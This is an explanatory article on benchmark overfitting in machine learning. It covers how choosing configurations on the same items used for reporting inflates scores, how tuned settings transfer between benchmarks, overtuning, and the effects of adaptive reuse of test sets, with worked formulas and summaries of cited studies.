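# Benchmark Overfitting and the Transfer of Tuned Configurations Between Benchmarks

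## What does it mean to tune a configuration on a benchmark?

Benchmark overfitting is a gain in score on the benchmark used for tuning that does not appear on fresh test questions or on other benchmarks for the same ability. Nearly every machine learning system has settings that it does not learn from data, and its builders choose them by trying several and keeping whichever scores best. They then tend to report that best score and reuse those settings in other work. But the score may be partly luck, and the settings may not be the best ones for a different set of questions.

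A program that answers questions about scientific papers can use retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up passages that seem relevant and gives them to a language model to write the answer. Its developers choose how long the passages are, how many the model reads, and whether to add a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the passages beforehand. With three lengths, three counts and a reranker on or off, there are 18 combinations. Each is a *configuration*, one complete choice of the settings that the system does not learn from data. In other systems the configuration might include the learning rate (the step size in training), the wording of a prompt, or the *harness*, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which a language model acts as an agent.

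To compare the 18 configurations, the builder needs a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Here, each *item* is a question with a reference answer, and the score is the percentage of questions the program gets right. The builder compares configurations and picks the winner using the *selection set*. A *held-out set* contains items that the builder doesn't use to make that choice.

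Real searches of this kind are larger. In *Machine Learning-Driven RAG System Design*, Orlova, Gubina and colleagues (2026) tested 648 configurations of a question-answering system for chemistry papers, using 50 questions from each of three subfields. They had reason to test so many, because the settings interact and their effects are hard to guess. For example, engineers usually add rerankers to improve results, but rerankers tended to lower scores in two of the three subfields. However, with 648 candidates and only 50 questions per subfield, luck can strongly affect the ranking. If answers were scored as right or wrong, each question would be worth two percentage points, so a couple of lucky answers could move a middling configuration past dozens of others.

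### Why the same items often serve for choosing and reporting

The textbook remedy is to divide the data into three parts. The system learns from the training set, the builder compares configurations on the validation set (the selection set, in the terms above), and the test set is used only to score one final configuration. Some recent work follows this practice or goes further. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, ranks models on 500 held-out items and includes a separate validation set with the same structure for others to use. *Strategist* (2026), which describes an automated search over reasoning strategies, uses four parts. The search program receives the training items in full but only total scores on the validation items. A "hidden" set, which the program never receives, helps to pick the final strategy, and the test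 set is used only for the score reported in the paper.

ML Foundations (2021), a set of university course slides, contrasts an ideal workflow that uses three datasets with the typical one that uses only two, in which researchers download a training set and a test set and use the test set repeatedly. This is called *adaptive reuse* when earlier scores shape each new attempt.

Benchmark organisers often withhold the answers to the official test items so that nobody can tune on them. This is one reason researchers choose configurations on the public validation set and then report their scores on it too. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) documents this practice in well-known code and papers. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the developers of the language model BERT searched exhaustively for the settings that did best on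 the public validation set, and for the smaller tasks also kept the best of several random restarts. The official example code for the software library PyTorch scores an image classifier on the ImageNet validation set after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. Several later image-model codebases print validation scores with the label "test".

A builder can avoid tuning on held-out items even without the official test answers. *ALRA* (2026), a paper on training small language models from larger ones, uses the public validation set as the held-out set when the test labels are unusable. For HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, that gives 10,042 held-out items, and the paper runs its exploratory analyses on the 39,905 labelled training items.

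Other benchmarks have no spare items, or cost too much to run. In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent improve another agent's harness on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 computer-terminal tasks with no official split. One full run cost about $180. They used all 89 tasks both to guide the improvements and to report the result. Halving the set would have made each task worth more than two points, which was also unattractive. Running time can also be a constraint. At about half an hour per configuration, the chemistry search took Orlova and colleagues some 324 hours of computing for each subfield.

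### Three reasons a tuned score may not carry over

The simplest reason a winning configuration's score can be too high is luck in which items were chosen. Fregonara and colleagues write a configuration's measured accuracy as its true accuracy plus an accidental term that depends on which items are in the dataset. A builder who keeps the highest-scoring configuration therefore favours both high true accuracy and a lucky accidental term. If all 18 configurations were equally good, one of them would still score highest, and its score would be above its true accuracy. This excess, called *selection inflation*, is the amount by which the winner's score on the selection set exceeds its expected score on fresh items of the same kind. It tends to grow with the number of configurations and shrink as the selection set gets larger.

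A configuration can also fit features peculiar to the benchmark. For example, if the question writers took most answers from abstracts, short passages will do well on the existing questions and on any new ones from the same writers, so a held-out set from that benchmark won't reveal this fit. A configuration can even fit the individual items. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports stress tests in which automated research agents could see single validation items and were told to push the validation score hard. The agents found strategies that did not reproduce without access to those items. Fresh items from the same source would expose this kind of fit.

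A configuration tuned on one benchmark may also do worse on another because the tasks differ. In one run by Ursekar and colleagues, a coding agent added a multi-step verification tool to a simple agent. Accuracy rose by 5.75 points on GAIA, whose questions take several steps to answer, and fell by 17.8 points on SimpleQA, whose short factual questions don't benefit from the extra steps. This difference between the tasks is enough to explain the result without luck or quirks of the questions.

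A benchmark's peculiarities are not always easy to tell from real differences. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) tested more than 100 existing models on new versions of the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD, built with nearly the same procedure but from new source texts. The models' average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by 3.8 points on newspaper articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Human readers lost at most 3.0 points. This suggests that the new questions were not much harder in themselves, and that a good part of the models' earlier success depended on the Wikipedia prose from which SQuAD was built. Whether that prose is a quirk of the benchmark or a legitimate part of the task depends on what the builder wants the system for.

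### Splitting the drop

Suppose the builder tunes on benchmark A and then runs the winner, unchanged, on benchmark B. Write s(A) for the winner's score on A's selection set, e(A) for its expected score on fresh items from A, and e(B) for its expected score on items from B. Then

s(A) − e(B) = (s(A) − e(A)) + (e(A) − e(B)).

The first bracket is selection inflation, which includes luck and any fit to individual items. The second is *distribution shift*, the change in expected score that comes from changing the kind of item. It includes any fit to A's general style and any real difference between the tasks.

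The table gives invented numbers, in percent, for four of the 18 configurations. "Default" stands for the settings the software came with.

| Configuration | Score on A's 100 selection items | Expected score, fresh items from A | Expected score, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 78 | 73 | 64 |
| Runner-up | 76 | 74 | 68 |
| Third | 71 | 70 | 61 |
| Default | 66 | 67 | 66 |

The Winner drops 14 points, from 78 to 64. Five of those are selection inflation (78 − 73) and nine are distribution shift (73 − 64). If B had been easier, with an expected score of 80, the shift would have been −7 (73 − 80) and the score would have risen by two. The 78 would still include five points of inflation, but nobody would notice them from the two scores alone.

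The builder can only estimate expected scores from finite sets of items, so the observed drop has a third term for sampling error on B. If the Winner scored 66 on 200 questions from B, the observed drop would be 5 + 9 − 2 = 12 points. A two-point error is normal, because the standard error of a 200-question score at that level is about 3.4 points.

The three-term version comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, who state it for error rates and call the terms the adaptivity, distribution and generalization gaps. They collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error was about one point at most. But they could not separate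 the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap for any single model, because the benchmarks' creators had not kept back a second random sample of images. A builder who sets aside part of A before tuning can separate them, because the held-out score estimates e(A) directly.

### Three claims, and which of them a benchmark supports

"The system scores 78%" can mean that the number is accurate, that this configuration is better than its rivals on questions like these, or that it is better on other questions too. These claims need different evidence. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list sufficient conditions for reading a score as an estimate of expected performance: the items are independent of the model, they are a random sample from one source, and there are enough of them. Choosing the configuration on those same items breaks the independence. In the table,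 the resulting score is off by five points.

A claim that one configuration is better than another on A can be right even when their scores are inaccurate, because the comparison depends only on the difference between the scores, and any inflation they share cancels out. Fregonara and colleagues' reasoning implies that the choice between two configurations is safe when their true difference is larger than the difference between their accidental terms. The Winner is truly better than the Default on A, by 73 to 67. But it is one point worse than the Runner-up, a gap small enough for noise to reverse. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, distinguish an inflated score from a bad choice, since a search can produce the first without the second. They use *overtuning* for a search that ends with a configuration that is worse on fresh data than one it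 had chosen earlier. If the builder had tried the Runner-up first and then switched to the Winner, the loss would be one point of overtuning.

No number of items from A is enough to support the claim about other questions. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues) calls this a matter of external validity, as opposed to the internal validity of a measurement on a single dataset. On B, the Winner scores below even the Default and four points below the best of the four configurations. That four-point gap is the Winner's *transfer regret* if no other configuration does better on B.

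Rankings have often carried over where scores have not. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested lost more than ten points on new images but kept almost the same order. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls rankings the main scientific export of benchmarks, though it excepts newer benchmarks that pool many tasks, where adding a few weak models can reorder the leaders. This record may not extend to tuning. The ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the original images, whereas configurations of a single system often differ by only a point or two, so their order is much easier to upset.

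### Measuring agreement between two rankings

A *rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 for exactly reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. For n configurations with no ties, Spearman's rho equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a configuration's two ranks. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of configurations that the two orderings rank the same way, minus the number they rank in opposite ways, divided by the total number of pairs.

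In the table, the top two configurations swap places between the selection scores and the expected scores on A. Two ranks change by one, so Σd² = 2 and rho = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Five of the six pairs agree and one does not, so tau = 4/6, or about 0.67. On B the order is Runner-up, Default, Winner, Third. Compared with the selection order, the ranks change by 2, 1, 1 and 2, so Σd² = 10 and rho = 0. Three pairs agree and three disagree, so tau is also 0. For these four configurations, the order on A's selection set did not predict the order on B.

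Both measures treat every position alike, so swapping the bottom two configurations would also give 0.8, even though it would do the builder no harm. Neither measure distinguishes a meaningful swap from a chance one. Fregonara and colleagues ranked eight models on a paraphrase-detection task, once after tuning on validation items and once after tuning on test items. A single neighbouring pair changed places, giving a rho of 0.976 and a tau of 0.929. *Run-to-run noise*, the variation in score when the same procedure is repeated with other random seeds or data splits, had a standard deviation of 1.34 points, and the two models were only 0.30 points apart, so their order was essentially down to chance.

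### Tuning on test scores is not training on test items

Tuning on a test set uses the answers only to compare finished candidates. A choice among 18 configurations can carry at most about four bits of information from the test answers into the system (log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2), whereas training on the test items can store the answers in it. Fregonara and colleagues did both on MNIST-1D, a small artificial digit-recognition benchmark. Their best network averaged 64.6% after ordinary tuning and 65.6% after tuning on the test items, while every network reached 100% when trained on those items.

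Test items can also leak into training data by accident. Liao and colleagues cite a finding that a tenth of the test images in CIFAR-100, another image benchmark, had duplicates in the training set, and they class such contamination separately from overfitting through reuse. Outsiders often cannot tell which test items a language model has already seen if it was trained on huge crawls of the web. Fresh items from the same source deal with both contamination and overfitting, but keeping a strict selection set does not help if a model saw the held-out questions during training. The concern here is systems that have never seen the answers but whose builders have looked at the scores.

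## How much does choosing the best configuration inflate its score?

In experiments, the measured inflation in the winning configuration's average score ranged from about 0.1 points with roughly 11,000 test items to about 3 points with a few hundred. A short calculation using the number of configurations, the number of items and how similar the configurations are accounts for much of that range. Overtuning is a separate, less common problem.

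### Why the highest of several noisy scores is too high

Suppose two configurations both have a true accuracy of 70%, but chance makes each one independently score either 68% or 72%, with equal probability. Both score 68% a quarter of the time, and otherwise at least one scores 72%. A builder who keeps the higher score therefore gets 71% on average, one point above the true accuracy. Each score is unbiased on its own, so the extra point comes from selecting the higher one.

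The same thing happens with any two scores X and Y, because

max(X, Y) = (X + Y)/2 + |X − Y|/2.

If the two configurations are equally good, the average of their scores has an expected value equal to their true accuracy. The higher score exceeds that average by half the gap between the scores, so on average it overstates the true accuracy by half the expected gap. In the example, the gap is 0 points half the time and 4 points half the time, so the expected gap is 2 points and the inflation is 1 point.

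*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments in randomised experiments, derives the general result from Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, so the expected maximum of several estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. This holds for any number of configurations, whether or not they are equally good. Statisticians call the effect the *winner's curse*. Some measure it by comparing the winning estimate with the true value of the best option, and others by comparing it with the true value of the option that won. In the invented example from the previous section, the Winner scored 78, its expected score was 73, and the best expected score was the Runner-up's 74. The excess is four points by the first measure and five by the second, which selection inflation uses.

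### Thirty equally good configurations

Now take 30 configurations, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and score them on 200 items. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points, and with this many items the scores roughly follow a normal distribution. The remaining ingredient is the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

m_N = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx,

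where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. Any of the N draws could be the highest, and the other N − 1 must then all fall below it. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the version for any rank. The integral has to be evaluated numerically, and comes to 0.56 for two draws and 2.04 for 30. If the configurations' errors are independent, the expected inflation is therefore 3.2 × 2.04, or about 6.6 points. The builder would report nearly 77% for a configuration that gets 70% in the long run.

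But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because all 30 configurations answer the same 200 items. If the sample happens to contain many hard questions, every score drops. To allow for this, write each configuration's error as

σ (√ρ · Z + √(1−ρ) · Eᵢ),

where σ is the standard error, ρ is the correlation between any two configurations' errors, Z is a piece of luck they all share, and Eᵢ is configuration i's own luck. Z adds the same amount to every score, so it can't affect which one wins, and it averages to zero over repeated samples. Only the individual part contributes to the inflation:

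expected inflation = σ · √(1−ρ) · m_N.

With a correlation of 0.8, the factor √(1−ρ) is 0.45 and the inflation falls from 6.6 points to about 3.0.

A builder can estimate the correlation ρ between two configurations by counting the items that only one of them gets right. If both have accuracy p and they disagree in this way on a share d of the items, then 1 − ρ = d / (2p(1−p)). At 70% accuracy, a correlation of 0.8 means that they disagree on about 17 of the 200 items. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 84.

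### More trials, more items and more similar configurations

The table gives the expected inflation in points for equally good configurations with a true accuracy of 70%.

| Configurations tried | 200 items, independent errors | 200 items, correlation 0.8 | 2,000 items, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
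| 1,000 | 10.5 | 4.7 | 3.3 |

Extra trials add less and less. Going from 30 configurations to 1,000 makes the inflation only about 1.6 times as large, so most of the damage is done early. The effect of extra items follows the square root, which means that a builder needs four times as many to halve the inflation. A large search on a tiny selection set is the worst combination. For a search the size of Orlova and colleagues', with 648 configurations and 50 questions, the formula gives about 20 points if the errors are independent and about 9 if their correlation is 0.8. (This assumes right-or-wrong scoring and equally good configurations at 70%, so it is closer to a worst case than to an estimate for their study.)

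Similarity between configurations can raise or lower the inflation. Configurations that give similar answers have highly correlated errors, which lowers it. Configurations that are similar in true quality but answer differently raise it, because luck then decides which one scores highest. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for configurations whose true quality varies. If λ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality, the inflation is multiplied by √(1−λ). For example, if the 30 configurations' true accuracies are spread around 70% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the same as the noise, then λ is one half, and with independent errors the inflation is 4.7 points instead of 6.6. The winner scores about 9.4 points above the average configuration, and half of that lead comes from its higher true accuracy.

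### An early warning about long searches

*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) is an early and influential account of how this noise affects tuning. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 points each. On each one, they tuned a kernel classifier, which predicts a point's class from its similarity to the training points. They scored each setting by four-fold cross-validation, training on three quarters of the data, testing on the remaining quarter, and rotating until every quarter had served as the test set. Because they had generated the data, they could also compute the true error. On average, the cross-validation error kept falling throughout the search, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly began to rise.

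They found signs of the same problem in 13 standard datasets. They compared a simple classifier, which had one setting for the influence of all the input features, with a flexible one, which had a separate setting for each feature. The flexible version includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could do no worse. In practice it was significantly better on only one dataset and significantly worse on most. On the "heart" dataset its test error was 22.8%, against 16.7% for the simple version, even though it had the better tuning score. The extra settings gave the search more ways to fit noise in the sample.

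Cawley and Talbot concluded that low variance in a tuning score matters at least as much as lack of bias. A bias shared equally by all configurations doesn't affect their ranking, but noise can change which one scores highest.

They also measured how much a common shortcut understates the error. A researcher using the shortcut tunes once on all the data, fixes the settings, and then estimates the error by cross-validation. The careful method repeats the tuning inside every fold, without the items used for testing. The shortcut gave a lower error estimate on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, with only two settings to tune. This gap was often as large as the typical difference between competing algorithms.

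### When a search ends on a worse configuration

Schneider and colleagues turned the rising error in Cawley and Talbot's experiment into a formal definition. At any point in a search, the *incumbent* is the configuration with the best selection score so far. Write a_t for the incumbent's expected score on fresh data after t trials. Then

overtuning after t trials = max(a_1, …, a_t) − a_t,

relative overtuning = overtuning / (max(a_1, …, a_t) − a_1).

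The denominator is the largest true improvement that any incumbent achieved over the first configuration. (Schneider and colleagues use error rates, which reverses the signs but gives the same quantities.) A relative overtuning of 0.1 means that the search lost a tenth of its best improvement. A value of 1 means that it lost all of it, and a value above 1 means that the selected configuration has worse true performance than the first.

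The trace below puts the earlier invented configurations in the order of a search and adds two more, called Overlooked and Late.

| Trial | Selection score | Expected score, fresh items | Incumbent | Overtuning | Relative overtuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Default | 66 | 67 | Default | 0 | undefined |
| 2. Third | 71 | 70 | Third | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Overlooked | 69 | 75 | Third | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Runner-up | 76 | 74 | Runner-up | 0 | 0 |
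| 5. Winner | 78 | 73 | Winner | 1 | 0.14 |
| 6. Late | 79 | 66 | Late | 8 | 1.14 |

At trial 5 the search replaces a configuration with a test score of 74 with one that scores 73. The best improvement so far was seven points (74 − 67), so the relative overtuning is 1/7. At trial 6 the search chooses a configuration whose selection score is one point higher but whose test score is below the Default's, so the whole improvement is lost. The Overlooked configuration had the highest test score, but it never became the incumbent, so missing it doesn't count as overtuning. Schneider and colleagues measure that loss separately as *test regret*, which was two points after trial 5.

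A search can have low overtuning and still find a poor configuration. In an example from the same paper, a search that tries only one configuration can't overtune, because it has no earlier incumbent to do worse than, but it ends with an error of 35%. A search of ten configurations overtunes by two points and ends with an error of 22%.

### How often the gain disappears

To find out how common overtuning is, Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning results, each with both validation and test scores:

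- FCNet has 62,208 configurations of small neural networks on four regression datasets.
- LCBench has 2,000 configurations of a neural network on each of 35 classification datasets.
- WDTB has about 400 random configurations for each combination of algorithm and dataset, on 45 datasets of tabular data.
- TabZilla covers 176 tabular datasets, with about 29 configurations per search.
- TabRepo covers 175 tabular datasets, with up to 200 random configurations per algorithm.
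- The "reshuffling" collection has searches of 500 configurations on ten two-class problems.
- PD1 has at least 1,300 configurations for each of the 18 deep-learning tasks they used.

In about 38.5% of the searches, tuning improved the true score by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. These searches were excluded because dividing by a gain close to zero makes relative overtuning meaningless. Among the rest, about 60% showed no overtuning, and 70% had a relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10% it was above 1, which means the search ended on a worse configuration than its first.

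Overtuning varied widely between collections. FCNet showed almost none. In TabRepo and the reshuffling collection, more than half of the searches overtuned and more than 15% lost their entire gain. The test scores are estimates from finite data, so some of the smaller cases of overtuning may be noise in the test set.

The reshuffling collection is the most useful for finding causes because it systematically varies the algorithm, the metric, the amount of data and the validation method. Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 14,400 of its searches. The odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 data points as with 500, and nearly 40% lower with five rounds of five-fold cross-validation than with a single validation set. The choice of algorithm mattered more. The odds for CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, were about five times those for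 a simple linear model. Longer searches overtuned more often, though the effect levelled off. The analysis was exploratory and left out interactions between these factors, so the exact ratios are only rough. The directions of the effects fit the theory, since more data and repeated cross-validation both reduce the noise in the score.

Stopping the search early helped only a little in their data. One likely reason is that a shorter search may also miss configurations that really are better.

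### Searches that learn from earlier scores

The formula for inflation assumes that each configuration is chosen without looking at the scores of the others. This is true of random search but not of *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to propose configurations that are likely to do well. If an early configuration scores well by luck, the search will try others like it, and those may get lucky on the same benchmark items.

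Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, compared the two methods on 64 datasets. They ran each search 100 times per dataset, with 250 configurations each time, and scored every configuration on both the validation set and a separate test set. With a single validation set, the accuracy of Bayesian optimisation's final configuration was inflated by an average of 3.3 points on the 29 two-class datasets and 2.9 points on the 19 with more classes. The median was 2.3 points in both groups, so a few datasets with large inflation pulled the averages up.

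On the main example, a census dataset called "adult", the inflation was 2.2 points with 500 validation items and 1.3 points with ten-fold cross-validation. For 500 items and 85% accuracy, the formula for 250 equally good configurations with independent errors gives about 4.5 points. The measured 2.2 points is about half that, even though this search could learn from earlier scores. We would expect a lower figure if the configurations made many of the same mistakes and differed in quality.

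To isolate the effect of learning from earlier scores, Schröder and colleagues averaged the gap between validation and test scores over all the configurations proposed at each step. In random search this average should stay near zero, because no selection has taken place yet, but in Bayesian optimisation it rose as the search went on. By the end of the search on the "adult" dataset, the average proposal's validation score was 0.8 points too high. The rise was statistically significant on 25 of the 29 two-class datasets and 16 of the 19 with more classes, but on only 3 of the 16 regression datasets.

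More data did not remove the difference between the methods. On "adult", the inflation from Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times that from random search with 100 validation items, and 3.3 times with 5,000. The ratio grew partly because random search had so little inflation left with 5,000 items. Still, a large selection set protects less against a search that adapts to it than the formula implies. Bayesian optimisation still found configurations with higher test scores, so its greater inflation is not a reason to prefer random search. This agrees with Schneider and colleagues' data, in which Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by smaller amounts. Something similar could happen on a larger scale when many research groups adapt to each other's published scores on one test set, which is the subject of the next section.

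### Tuning 36,000 models with and without the test set

Fregonara and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on what happens when researchers tune on the test set. They used five datasets: MNIST-1D, CIFAR-10, and the GLUE language tasks RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). They did 30 runs for each of eight models on each dataset. In each run, they randomly split the data into a training set and equally large validation and test sets, then trained the model with 30 random configurations. From those 30, they picked the configuration with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. In total, they trained 7,200 models per dataset and 36,000 across all five.

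Their measure is the test score of the configuration picked on the test set minus the test score of the configuration picked on the validation set. The two sets are the same size and come from the same source, so picking on one should not find truly better configurations, on average, than picking on the other. The mean difference therefore estimates selection inflation.

The table's third column gives the formula's result for 30 equally good configurations with independent errors, at each dataset's average accuracy. All figures except the item counts are in percentage points.

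| Dataset | Test items per run | Formula | Measured inflation, mean of 8 models | Range over the 8 models | Run-to-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 3.7 | 1.13 | 0.72 to 1.56 | 1.76 to 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.29 |
| RTE | 509 | 4.2 | 1.80 | 1.26 to 2.81 | 1.75 to 2.73 |
| MRPC | 750 | 2.7 | 1.28 | 0.99 to 1.58 | 1.21 to 1.41 |
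| CoLA | 1,763 | 1.8 | 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.97 |

The measured inflation is between a quarter and a half of what the formula gives. The order of the datasets is nearly what the formula predicts, with the most inflation on the smallest test set and the least on the largest. Real configurations are neither equally good nor independent, and often one of them is better than all the others. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs and 41% of the MNIST-1D runs, the two winners had the same test score, almost always because they were the same configuration. On MRPC this happened in only 13% of runs.

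For 35 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, the mean inflation was smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation. The exceptions were four models on MRPC and one on RTE, where it reached 1.25 times the standard deviation. Fregonara and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is mild, which seems fair for a single score, since another random split could easily have moved it by more. But averaging over several runs shrinks run-to-run noise, which can move a score either way, without removing the inflation, which always pushes the score up.

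They also checked whether the gain on CIFAR-10 carried over to CIFAR-10.1, the 2,000 new images that Recht and colleagues had collected, and found that it did not. On the new images, the configurations picked on the validation set averaged 86.16%, and the ones picked on the test set averaged 86.12%. So tuning on the test set had neither improved the models nor harmed them noticeably. Both groups had scored around 94% on the original images, so accuracy fell by nearly eight points on the new ones, compared with an inflation of 0.12 points. Picking configurations directly on CIFAR-10.1 gave 86.55%. Some of that extra 0.4 points is probably inflation too, because they chose and scored those configurations on the same 2,000 images.

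### Does the inflation change which model wins?

The effect on rankings depends on whether all models are tuned in the same way. Fregonara and colleagues first tuned one model at a time on the test set, while its seven rivals kept their ordinary scores. In 18 of the 40 cases, the tuned model overtook at least one rival. When all eight models were tuned on the test set, the average rankings changed only by two swaps between neighbours, one on MRPC and one on CoLA. In both pairs, the gap between the models was much smaller than the run-to-run noise (0.14 points against 0.88 on CoLA). The top model stayed the same on all five datasets. Real leaderboards often mix models that had very different amounts of tuning, a problem discussed in a later section.

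The inflation cancels out only if it is about the same for every model. In this experiment it nearly was, but Cawley and Talbot found that a popular evaluation procedure inflated the scores of one type of classifier more than another. In that procedure, researchers tune on the first five splits of a dataset and then use the median settings for all the splits. The difference was significant on 5 of 13 datasets and favoured the same classifier each time. On "heart", the benefit was 1.01 points for one and 0.27 for the other. Reused test items were only part of the cause, because taking a median also hides how unstable a tuning method is. The methods with the noisiest tuning gained the most, which suggests that equal access to the test data does not guarantee equal inflation.

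Another reason not to rely too heavily on the stable rankings is that they come from averages over 30 runs, whereas many published comparisons use only one or a few. Within a single run, tuning everything on the test set reversed the order of an average of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs of models, depending on the dataset. That is about half as many reversals as between two ordinary runs with different splits. Some of the rankings were also only narrowly stable. On MRPC, the best model led the second by 0.27 points after ordinary tuning and by 0.09 after tuning on the test set.

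The experiment also covers only fairly light tuning. Fregonara and colleagues used random search with 30 configurations, and they acknowledge that Bayesian optimisation or manual tuning might produce larger gaps. When they reran one MNIST-1D model with 100 configurations and 10,000 test items, the inflation remained small. But all the tasks were small image and language classification problems, and on most of them the best and worst of the eight models were several points apart. On CIFAR-10 the models were so far apart that only one of the eight could overtake another even with an unfair advantage, so the stable ranking there is weak evidence about the effect of tuning. Prompts, retrieval settings and agent harnesses often have to be compared on a hundred items or fewer, with candidates whose scores are much closer together than these models' were.

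## Does a test set stop working after many people have tuned on it?

Researchers who looked for overfitting from repeated use of the test set found very little on two image benchmarks and in 120 Kaggle competitions, although in theory a test set can become almost useless after about as many submissions as it has items. But those leaderboards ranked entries by a single score, and recent work shows that benchmarks that also publish a score for each task are easier to exploit.

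### Why ordinary error bounds fail

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, explain how adaptive reuse of a test set builds up in a research field. Teams try many models, publish the best one, and copy designs, settings and code from each other's papers. A new model therefore includes choices that people made after seeing earlier test scores, even if its builders test it only once.

To see what difference this makes, first suppose that a builder fixes k models before scoring any of them on n items. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives

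P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n).

A test set needs about 53,000 items to keep the scores of 1,000 models all within one point of their true values with 95% probability, and about 88,000 items to do the same for a million models. The required size grows with the logarithm of the number of models, so testing a thousand times as many models takes only about two thirds more items.

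This calculation assumes that each model is independent of the test items, but a model designed after seeing earlier scores is not, because those scores depend on the items. One way to repair the bound is to cover every model that the builder might have submitted under any earlier scores. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) count these models in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. A score on n items can take n + 1 values, so k rounds could lead a builder with a fixed strategy to as many as (n + 1)^(k−1) different models. The logarithm of that number grows in proportion to k rather than log k, so the error bound rises from roughly √(log k / n) to roughly √(k / n), ignoring smaller factors.

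### Climbing a leaderboard with coin flips

An error of √(k / n) can really happen. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that reaches it without using any knowledge of the task. Suppose the leaderboard uses n items with hidden yes-or-no answers. The attacker then does the following:

1. Make k submissions by flipping a coin for every answer.
2. Send them in and note their scores.
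3. Throw away the ones that scored below 50%.
4. For each item, take the majority answer among the rest, and submit the result.

With 4,000 items, the scores of the random submissions have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points around 50%. The ones the attacker keeps average about 50.6%, and a majority vote combines their small advantages. After 400 random submissions, the attacker has kept about 200, and their majority answer is right on about 57% of the leaderboard items. After 1,600, it is right on about 64%. Quadrupling the number of submissions doubles the advantage over 50%, which is the √k growth in the bound.

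On fresh items the final submission still gets 50%, because the scores contained no information about those items. The luckiest of the 400 random submissions would score about 52.3% on the test set, so combining the submissions triples the inflation from picking the highest score, even though only the last submission uses the earlier results.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, using 4,000 of them to compute the leaderboard score. The leaderboard soon showed a strong improvement, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance. Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places, which is too fine to prevent the attack. The attack works as long as the published scores are accurate to within about 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items.

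Mania and colleagues point out that the coin-flip attack resembles the common practice of combining models that have scored well, so an honest team could carry out a mild version of it by accident.

### Publishing only clear improvements

Organisers can protect a test set by revealing less about it, for example by adding random noise to every published score. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) reports that, for k submissions and n test examples, this reduces the worst-case error from √(k / n) to roughly k^(1/4)/√n, so the test set needs to grow with √k instead of k. There is little room to do better if every submission must get an accurate score. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) cites proofs that, under standard assumptions, no computationally efficient method can stay even mildly accurate beyond about n² adaptive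 submissions.

Blum and Hardt get around this limit by having the leaderboard report only the best score so far, so it doesn't need an accurate score for every failed attempt. Their Ladder mechanism compares each new submission with the best published score. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score. For example, with a margin of one point and a best score of 70, the leaderboard still shows 70 after a submission that scores 70.6, but shows 71 after one that scores 71.3.

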